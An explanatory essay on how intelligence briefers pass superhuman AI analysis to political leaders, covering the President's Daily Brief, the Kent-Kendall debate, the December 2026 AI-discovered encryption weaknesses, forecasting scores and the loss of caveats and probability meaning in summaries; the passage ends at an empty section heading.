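# How human briefers should relay superhuman AI analysis to political decision makers

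## What does a briefer do, and what changes when the analyst is a machine?

Governments employ analysts to study the world for leaders who have no time to do it themselves. Little of what the analysts write reaches a president or prime minister in its original form. A briefer selects the few items that matter that day, shortens them, explains them to the leader in person, answers questions and vouches for the analysis. An intermediary is anyone in the chain between analyst and leader, including editors and chiefs of staff.

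In *AI and Expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes leaders' reliance on intelligence services as delegation. Leaders hand over their "senses and sense-making" because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile site. In return, they expect less uncertainty and some advantage over their rivals.

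Until recently, the analysts behind a briefing were always people. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA used AI in April 2026 to produce a report with no human involvement. A machine that only writes faster than an analyst raises familiar questions of quality control. A machine that is more accurate than any available expert is a harder case, because the briefer has to vouch for a judgement that they could not have reached and may be unable to check.

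### From raw report to the president's desk

The best-documented briefing chain is the one behind the President's Daily Brief (PDB), the daily intelligence summary for the US president and a few senior officials. David Priess, a former CIA officer, tells the PDB's history in Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*. In June 1961 John F. Kennedy's military aide, tired of overlapping, jargon-filled publications, asked two CIA officers for one concise document that would fit in a suit pocket. They produced a prototype overnight. The document was named the President's Daily Brief in December 1964.

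Suppose that one morning in 1995 an intercepted phone call and a satellite photograph both suggest that a general is moving troops towards his own capital. A CIA analyst who has followed the country for years puts the two together, remembers that the general held exercises on that road last spring, and concludes that a coup is likely but far from certain. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study of the President's Daily Brief under three presidents, gives the timetable this judgement would have followed.

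The staff who assemble the PDB meet early, a day before delivery. Briefers just back from their morning rounds report what their readers asked about. The staff compare those interests with new material from secret sources and the stories in four newspapers, then choose the next day's items. Drafting runs from midmorning to late afternoon. By eight in the evening a draft is ready for the CIA's head of analysis and its director, who can receive it at home by secure fax if necessary. Editing continues through the night. William Webster, who directed the agency under George H. W. Bush, recalled that he reviewed the draft just before bed and used the drive to the White House to catch up on changes made as late as four in the morning.

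During those hours, analysts in other offices and agencies also read the draft, object to it, and either agree on wording or record their dissent. This process is called coordination. In 1995 it happened mostly inside the CIA. A 2004 law created the post of director of national intelligence, who has overseen the PDB since then. The most thoroughly coordinated product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US agencies' formal joint assessment of one question. Coordination is one of the few points at which a qualified person can call a judgement wrong before a leader hears it, and it has recently weakened. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported that the CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the analytical group in the director's office, so leaders receive fewer reports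 that combine the agencies' views. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, cites a *New York Times* report that the current director, Jay Clayton, wants to restore coordination across all 18 agencies.

The printed book is ready by 5:30 a.m., and between 6 and 9 a.m. the briefers take it to its readers at home, in their cars or in their offices. In Spyscape's *The President's Daily Brief*, one briefer describes arriving at headquarters at 2:30 a.m. and absorbing the equivalent of about 20 graduate-level essays in three hours to prepare for a 15-minute briefing. When briefers cannot answer a question, they take it back to the agency's specialists, who reply later that day or the next morning.

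A briefing is closer to an examination than a reading. Under the first President Bush, the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and his deputy, Robert Gates, questioned the briefer before the president did. They would ask, "Why do you think that?" and "Do you have any evidence for that?" On the Saturday before the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the last item in the briefing book was the CIA's view that such an attempt was very likely. Bush asked Gates, "Should I take this seriously?" Gates said yes and gave his reasons. He was a former deputy director of the CIA and a Soviet specialist, and the president wanted someone who knew the subject to vouch for the written judgment. Treverton found that officials in all three administrations he studied valued the briefers at least as much as the document.

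How the President's Daily Brief (PDB) is distributed and used varies by president. Richard Nixon at one point limited its formal circulation to himself and Henry Kissinger. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)* describes a 1970 memorandum to Kissinger that mentions a "widely shared suspicion" that Nixon never read it at all. By the end of Barack Obama's presidency, more than 50 people were receiving the PDB, in three versions with different levels of secrecy.

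In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee brings the heads of the intelligence agencies together with senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The committee dates from 1936 and is now part of the Cabinet Office. Cabinet Office staff draft a paper, experts from across government debate it, and the committee agrees on one text for ministers. Policy officials therefore help to decide the judgement itself, which is hard to reconcile with the doctrine that shaped the CIA.

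### How close should analysts stand to leaders?

That doctrine comes from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who worked in wartime intelligence and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. After the war his research unit moved to the State Department, which scattered the unit's staff among the regional policy bureaus. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, by the CIA analyst Davis, describes how Kent saw intelligence as a service in which analysts stand behind policymakers "with the book open at the right page", point out the stubborn fact that the policymakers have missed, and on request compare courses of action without recommending one.

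Kent saw several problems with having analysts work directly for policy officials. The officials would use them as operators or swamp them with trivial questions, though he thought good administration could deal with much of that. He could find no cure for slant, the gradual bending of analysis towards what the officials hope or fear. So he proposed that intelligence keep its own organisation and judgement while both sides work constantly to know each other. In 1949 he thought being too far from policy was the greater danger, which people who cite him in favour of distance tend to forget. His view later shifted, and he warned that analysts who went "downtown" would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

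Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run Latin American analysis at the CIA and its predecessor, reviewed the book in 1949 and disliked most of it. Kent feared corrupted analysis, but Kendall feared that even scrupulous analysis would be of no use to anyone with power. He accused Kent of a compulsive preoccupation with prediction, as if the course of events were "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and the analyst's job were to read it out. Kendall thought a leader gets little from being told only that General de Gaulle will take power on a certain date. He wanted a conditional forecast that identified the factors that would decide whether de Gaulle came to power and how outside action could influence them. He also objected that Kent's analysts had to confine themselves to foreign affairs, so their reports never considered any US policy except the one in force, and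 that they wrote for mid-level planners instead of the elected politicians who made the major decisions.

Davis doubts that the two men ever had a real debate. Kendall was nearly alone in his view, and Kent seems to have ignored him. But Gates made much of the same case in the 1980s. He headed CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, after working on the White House's National Security Council staff. Gates had noticed that CIA analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. He wanted each assessment to spell out what it implied for US policy, and he wanted analysts "down in the trenches with the policymakers". He feared that their work would be irrelevant, as he had seen happen when he was on the receiving end. Many analysts resisted, and Davis, who was teaching a course for them at the time, recalls that they regularly cited Kent against Gates. Gates also recognised that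 working closely with policymakers could politicise analysis. As director in 1992, he gave an address on guarding against this, which the CIA included in its collection *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014).

AI analysis does not obviously favour either camp. A language model has no boss in a policy bureau and no promotion to hope for, so it seems to have the independence Kent wanted, but the person who writes its instructions may be closely involved in policy. The model can also produce Kendall's conditional forecasts in any quantity, for any option an official types in, and this pulls analysis towards policy whether or not anyone has decided that it should. Kent, Kendall and Gates also assumed, without having reason to say so, that other people in the building could argue with the analyst.

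### An analyst the briefer cannot match

Analysis is superhuman on a given kind of question if it is more accurate than the best available human experts. A system might beat every specialist at estimating whether a currency will collapse within six months, where it can be scored against hundreds of past cases, and be no better than a well-read amateur at guessing what one ageing dictator will do when his son dies. Calling the whole system superhuman would give its guess about the dictator credit it had earned only on currencies.

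When the analysis really is superhuman, the briefer also becomes a delegator, relying on a machine to understand what they cannot, just as the leader relies on the briefer.

A briefer who takes in 20 essays before dawn has always known less than the people who wrote them, but the gap in method was much smaller. The briefer and the analyst had similar training, read the same sort of evidence and made the same sort of mistakes, so the briefer could call, ask what the conclusion rested on, and tell a solid answer from an evasive one. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst entertained and the source biases they weighed "do not travel with the document", but the briefer could recover them in those calls because a human analyst still remembered them.

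A briefer can put the same questions to an AI system and will get fluent answers, but they will be hard to judge. If the system is right more often than the best experts, some of its correct conclusions will look wrong to those experts, so a briefer who finds the reasoning strange has learned little about whether it is sound. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair 2025), an essay on military decisions and unexplainable AI, opens with a human precedent. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march his army deep into enemy territory and leave his supply lines behind. William Tecumseh Sherman, as good a judge as any Grant had, predicted defeat, but Grant went ahead and took Vicksburg. Grant and Sherman could debate the plan as fellow generals, which a briefer cannot do with a system whose advantage lies in patterns across more cases than a person could read.

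The briefer's check on the analysis becomes weaker. A briefer can still confirm that a cited report exists, notice that the system had no access to last night's cable, and see that someone asked it the wrong question, but can no longer judge the central inference on its merits.

Leaders' habits of trust may also be poorly suited to machine analysts. In an account that Treverton quotes, Scowcroft said that decision makers accept an agency's facts almost wholesale and its interpretations a little less readily, but are so sceptical of its predictions that they often treat them as one more opinion. This was sensible with human analysts. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, the CIA forecast that Daniel Ortega would beat Violeta Chamorro. Bush bet his briefer an ice cream cone that the agency was wrong, and won. But a president who bet on his hunches against a system with a superhuman record on elections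 would lose more often than he won. The order Scowcroft described would then be partly wrong, because leaders would be most sceptical of predictions even where the machine's record gave them the most reason to believe it.

### Distortion, laundering and over-deference

Three things can go wrong as people pass such analysis up to decision makers, and a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. An AI system has a superhuman record on one kind of question, whether armies massed at a border will cross it. It estimates a 30% chance that a country will invade its neighbour within 60 days, with the caveat that none of its sources comes from inside that country's general staff.

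Distortion is an unintended change in the content or certainty of a judgement as people pass it on. For example, an editor who is short of space might change an estimate of a three-in-ten chance of invasion to "invasion is unlikely" and cut the note about sources. The briefer repeats the phrase, and the leader concludes that there will be no war.

Laundering means passing on a claim in a way that hides its real source or makes a preference look like a neutral finding. Here the briefer knows that the leader distrusts computers and presents the 30% figure as "our analysts' assessment". The figure is unchanged, but the leader now believes that experienced people weighed the evidence and reached it, and will ask questions based on that belief, such as which of them disagreed.

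Over-deference is giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the leader asks whether the neighbour's government would survive an invasion. The briefer asks the same system and relays its answer with the same assurance, although nobody has tested the system on the survival of governments. An authoritative style makes this mistake easier to make. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may overweight them. The opposite error, under-deference, would be to lower the 30% to 10% on a hunch.

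Politicisation differs from all three because it is defined by motive. It means shaping or selecting analysis to suit what a leader, an agency or the analyst wants. If the president has just announced a summit with the would-be invader, and the briefer leaves the item out of the morning's book for that reason, that is politicisation, even though nobody has garbled the estimate, disguised its origin or trusted it too much. The categories can overlap. An official who wants to arm the neighbour might rerun the system with different instructions until it returned 60%, then circulate that figure as the machine's neutral finding, which is politicisation by laundering. But the categories still need different remedies. A rule that every probability must reach the leader exactly as the system produced it would have stopped the editor who wrote "unlikely", but not the briefer who left the item out.

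## What AI analysis reaches leaders now, and how good is it?

The invasion estimate was hypothetical, but governments already have to deal with real AI output. Most of the uses they have described publicly are drafting and sorting inside intelligence agencies. In late 2026, AI models also made mathematical discoveries serious enough that the US and British governments commented publicly on them.

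### AI inside the agencies

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, revealed in a speech on 9 April 2026 that AI had recently generated an intelligence report for the first time in the agency's history, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects the year before. Semafor reported that no human took part in writing the report. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or says whether an analyst checked it or a policymaker read it. The episode is evidence that the CIA is willing to try AI-written reports, but it provides very little evidence of how good the report was.

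Ellis also said that the agency plans to build "AI co-workers" into its analysts' software. They will sort incoming material, flag trends for people to examine, edit drafts for clarity and check them against the agency's standards for sourcing and argument. He said that analysts will still do the thinking and that humans will stay in the process. But he also said that the tools would help draft key judgements, the short list of conclusions at the front of an assessment and often the only part that a busy reader finishes. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of these conclusions can still reject it, but is reviewing an answer instead of producing one. That makes it hard to separate drafting from thinking in the part of the assessment that matters most to a leader.

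Semafor reported that Ellis expects AI co-workers on all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. Within a decade, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents, and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. Some of the pressure for change comes from analysts. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, writes in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the US agencies could become obsolete before they notice unless they radically change how they work.

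The CIA also wants several suppliers. Ellis said it could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to loosen its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the White House ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. Anthropic brought a legal challenge. Buying from several companies protects an agency against such disputes, but it complicates the briefer's job because each model has its own record of accuracy. If the agency changes models, a briefer who vouched for the old one based on its past scores needs new evidence to vouch for its replacement.

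Less is public about other governments. Semafor noted that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024. Some politicians have also begun asking chatbots questions without a briefer. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT records it had obtained from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion.

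### How the encryption findings travelled

The encryption warnings of December 2026 show much more of the chain, because people at several points along it have described what they passed on.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. The two main methods for securing web traffic are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind both. Nobody has built one yet, but the US standards agency, NIST, has issued replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, and organisations were planning to move to them over several years.

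*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests advanced models. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China would steal it, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. He names no sources for this account, and the companies' later public statement contains nothing about what more computing power might achieve.

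On Monday 30 November Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that the company had first shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic said that the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in that branch of mathematics.

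Two days later the government went public, which VandeHei says was sooner than the companies had expected. In a press release, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day the NSA issued a calmer statement jointly with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Eight technology companies endorsed the call to upgrade. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptographer who was surprised that the NSA issued such a warning and called it "quite rare".

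Neither government text identified the discoveries, so readers assumed they were the ones they had heard about on Monday. The NSA's push had no connection to Anthropic's disclosures about the new standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that the push followed those disclosures. Matishak and Martin were more careful and wrote that the connection was unclear.

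On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), corrected this, telling journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, ones "currently in use". Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, declined to name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The prime minister's office said the same day that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment.

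This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the two governments had heard about the discovery from the other. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that British specialists had worked through the mathematics, but it could also mean that they trusted American colleagues who had. A minister in London would want to know which, because the British view is a second opinion only if British specialists did their own check.

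On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic officially confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The *Financial Times* had reported this two days earlier, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The White House circulated the companies' statement with one from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to calm people after a week of seemingly mixed messages. Its title comes from a US official who also assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

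### Four descriptions of one threat

Over four days, officials and companies described the same discoveries in different terms. The British version below comes from The News International's report *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

| Who | How they described the threat | What was under threat |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, 2 December | "significant" | systems protecting sensitive information |
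| NSA, CISA and White House cyber office, 2 December | not "immediate and widespread" | the affected cryptography |
| British prime minister's office, 3 December | possibly serious, but neither imminent nor pervasive | encryption |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | not "immediate" | the public |

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American texts. They are compatible. The NSA was describing the combined danger from the AI discoveries and future quantum computers, while the joint text covered only the AI advances. The NSA was also writing for people who guard long-lived secrets, and it pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read once they can. An attack that becomes practical in five years is a significant threat today to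 a document that must stay secret for 20, even though it is not an immediate one.

A hurried reader would also miss that the three agencies' joint wording denied only that the threat was both immediate *and* widespread. It left open an attack on a few valuable targets next week, or on everybody in three years. The British version rules out both, since it describes the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive. British officials may have had grounds for the stronger claim, but it is at least as likely that somebody in Downing Street or the newsroom took the two phrases to mean the same thing.

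Anthropic and OpenAI left out "widespread" and referred to a threat to the public instead of a threat to the cryptography. If VandeHei is right that an attack would take enormous computing power, only a rich state or a large company could mount one, probably against another state's secrets. Such an attack would pose no immediate threat to the public, but a prime minister would still want to hear about it.

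Nobody offered a probability, a date or a confidence level (how good the basis for a judgement is, as distinct from how likely the event is), so investors had to guess. The Rupture Brief gives bitcoin's price as about $59,600 at Tuesday's close, before the NSA's warning. On Saturday it jumped from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the companies' statement, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

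### What readers could not check

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so no outsider could test their claim that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly". More importantly, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Those two possibilities call for very different reactions. If breaking a standard would have taken a billion years and now takes a million, the weakening has almost no practical importance.

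*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how little help the usual authorities gave. NIST, which sets the civilian cryptography standards, published one short statement late on 3 December. It named no algorithms and seemed to address only Anthropic's published paper. Academic cryptographers mostly kept quiet, and Soghoian understands that those who knew the details had promised secrecy. The best technical clues came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

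People with good reputations filled the gap with inferences. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the government had briefed his firm and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, studied which methods the NSA's guidance told operators to remove and inferred that common elliptic curves could be attacked without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier relayed a source's claim that one such curve was "broken", but added that cryptographers define the term differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that everyone was reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. An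 adviser could have based a credible briefing for a minister on any one of these people, but its conclusion would have depended on which one the adviser chose.

There is a decent case for the secrecy, because naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and the main advice, to switch sooner, holds under nearly every version of the facts. But how fast to switch, and what to replace first, depends on the missing details. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, asked most users for a "measured approach", which is hard to reconcile with the NSA's "immediately". A leader would also need to know that one of the companies urging everyone to adopt the new standards said on Monday it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of them. NIST said it remained confident, and the companies said the withheld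 weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In the United States, much of this chain runs through Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA and the President's Daily Brief as director of national intelligence. Since October he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members Trump announced: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead and Americans benefit.

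VandeHei thinks the NSA's quiet role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. He says the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He argues that no other federal agency has the people to do this. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which signed the joint statement in December, had no place in the task force when it began.

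The arrangement gives the president one official who can call on the government's best mathematicians and also knows the companies. That official answers to the president for American leadership in AI while supervising the agencies that judge how dangerous the technology is. Sherman Kent worried about a similar arrangement. VandeHei reports no interference by Clayton in the encryption case and praises the cooperation as "smart, proactive thinking", but does not say who briefed Trump or what they told him.

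### How accurate is it?

How far a leader should trust an AI finding depends on what kind of question it answers, and the encryption case raises five kinds. The technical question is whether the mathematical weakness exists, which somebody can prove or demonstrate. The diagnostic question is whether the evidence shows that an intruder has already used it against a particular network. The forecasting question is whether a foreign laboratory will find the same weakness within a year. The question of intent calls for a judgement about whether that country's leader means to use it against power stations. The question of value is whether the government should tell the public.

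AI's record is strongest on proofs and technical findings. The three US agencies wrote in their joint statement that the newest models had solved some of the most complex open problems in mathematics. Human experts had tried and failed to solve those problems, so this already compares AI with them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two more findings, both by a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects systems in use. Findings like these are all successes, so a briefer cannot tell from them how often the same model's claimed discoveries are wrong.

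The error rate matters less than usual for this kind of question, because other people can often check each result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover the secret keys. A machine-checked proof helps with the AES result, which is a subtler speed-up, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states what everyone thinks it does.

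It is unclear whether the discoveries withheld in December were superhuman. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, so the world's public cryptographers had missed them. But the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and Soghoian asks whether it found the weaknesses years ago and kept them secret. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", but this is only modest evidence against that possibility, since the NSA may not share its best codebreaking even with Britain.

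*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a large study comparing AI with physicians at diagnosis, which appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they were ready to name the disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

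The design resembles intelligence work in one way, since the system had to decide what to ask for next rather than read a finished file. But a comparison with generalists can't show that its analysis is superhuman, because specialists know more about conditions such as rare blood disorders. Every case also had a known answer, and the test results were not forged. An analyst trying to work out who broke into a ministry's network has to deal with false evidence planted by an opponent, and may never learn the truth. The study supports taking AI diagnosis seriously, but a briefer could not use its 83% figure to say how reliable a judgement about a cyberattack is.

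Forecasts are easier to score because the outcome eventually becomes known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an invasion a 30% chance scores 0.09 if it does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

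*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoids the main problem in testing AI forecasts, that a model may have read about an event in its training data, by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Its questions come from prediction markets and from regularly updated data on subjects such as economics and armed conflict. On a sample of 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model of the time. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported an error score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. That is roughly the difference between giving 72% and 68% to things that turn out to be true. The institute projected that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026.

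That date has passed, and several generations of models have appeared since GPT-4.5, so the 2025 gap is weak evidence of how today's systems perform. But the projection doesn't establish that the crossing happened. Before calling a forecast superhuman, a briefer needs a current score for the model that produced it, on questions similar to the one the leader has asked.

Judgements of intent are much harder to score. If a model concludes that a foreign president does not want war, whether war comes won't show if the model was right. The president may change his mind and start one, or he may want one and be talked out of it by his generals. His private papers might settle the question in 40 years. Researchers could test models on old crises whose archives are already open, but a model trained on the histories has, in effect, been given the answers. Papers released after the model's training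 ended would make a fairer test, though they are few and favour countries that open their archives. The best available substitute is to turn the judgement into forecasts, such as whether the president will call up reservists by June, and score those. Accurate forecasts are some evidence that the model is right about the president's intentions, but much weaker evidence than a record of correct judgements of intent would be.

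Choices between values cannot be scored for accuracy. A government that finds a weakness in encryption that everyone uses, for example, can keep it secret and read its enemies' messages, or reveal it so that hospitals and banks can repair their systems. The US has a formal procedure for weighing such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian thinks favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. An AI system might estimate better than any official how many hospitals would stay exposed and how much intelligence would be lost. But it could not be more accurate than a minister about how much intelligence is worth giving up to protect hospitals, since no later event will prove either right. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in that decision.

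## What is lost when a judgement is summarised and passed upward?

Even if a briefer has checked a model's scores and decided to trust its forecast, several people will still shorten the forecast before the leader hears it. Most will be trying to help, but they can unintentionally change its meaning.

### How doubts disappear

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" to describe what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence.

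In the imagined case of the general moving troops towards his capital, the analyst writes that a coup is likely but far from certain. The editor has only that sentence and shortens it to "a coup is likely". The briefer tells the president's chief of staff that the agency expects a coup, and the chief of staff tells the president that there is going to be one. Each stayed close to what they had received, but treated someone else's inference as a fact.

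When a summary passes on a conclusion without its evidence, which is called uncertainty absorption, the president can no longer examine the evidence and has to judge the claim by who is making it. Leaders need such summaries because nobody could read the full evidence for every item in the morning briefing. A good summary still includes the doubts about its conclusion, even though it leaves out most of the evidence.

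Suppose a caveat has an 80% chance of surviving each of four handovers on its way to the leader. A briefer can't restore a caveat they never saw, so the chance that it arrives is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. Two independent caveats would both arrive only 17% of the time. For a single caveat to arrive nine times in ten, each person would have to keep it about 97% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. In practice, editors will tend to cut the same dull caveats and keep the same vivid ones, so the average chance of arrival would probably be somewhat higher than 41%.

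Losing the evidence also makes it hard to combine reports. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes two hypothetical analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. A leader who hears only the two figures might settle on 35%, but an analyst who knew about both the imports and the exercises would presumably go above 40%.

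If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack in light of both. The arms imports raised the odds about eightfold, from 1:19 to 3:7. The exercises raised them nearly thirteenfold, from 1:19 to 2:3. Applying both increases to the original odds gives about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%. An AI system that had read both reports could reach 84% directly. Each analyst would think the system far too confident, and so might a briefer who had spoken to both.

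### What does "likely" mean?

Probabilities also get lost when people turn them into words. Sherman Kent discovered this by accident in 1951, after a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

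Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that assigned odds to five phrases. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Opponents, whom Kent called the "poets", complained of bogus precision and pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning. Kent admitted that they were right about the readers ("I am not reconciled; I deplore it") and gave up on an official vocabulary. In a survey from the same period, reported by Wark in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, respondents generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed widely about other terms.

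American analysts now have an official vocabulary. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out seven bands:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
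| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The editor who changed a 30% chance of invasion to "unlikely" followed this scale correctly, and still misled the leader.

Readers understand probability words much better when they can see the numbers beside them. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people, about half of them Australians, read sentences from US intelligence reports and said what range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. Their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only words, and by 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. Putting the scale behind a link, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped little. The participants did worst on "unlikely".

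This measure penalises precise answers. Somebody who took "very unlikely" to mean 10–15%, well inside the official range of 5–20%, would score only 33%. But the advantage of numbers doesn't depend on this measure. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, used three different measures with 1,202 people, and numbers, with or without words, beat words alone on all three.

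Words can also mislead when two advisers use the same one. *Combining Probability Forecasts* reports eight experiments in which people who heard two advisers call an event "likely" tended to conclude that it was very likely. When the advisers gave numbers, people usually averaged them. Becoming more certain makes sense if the advisers have different evidence, like the analysts who knew about the arms imports and the exercises, but not if both are relaying the same AI forecast. A president who hears "likely" from the CIA and then from the Pentagon could become more certain even though both got it from the same run of the same model.

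### Was bin Laden in the house?

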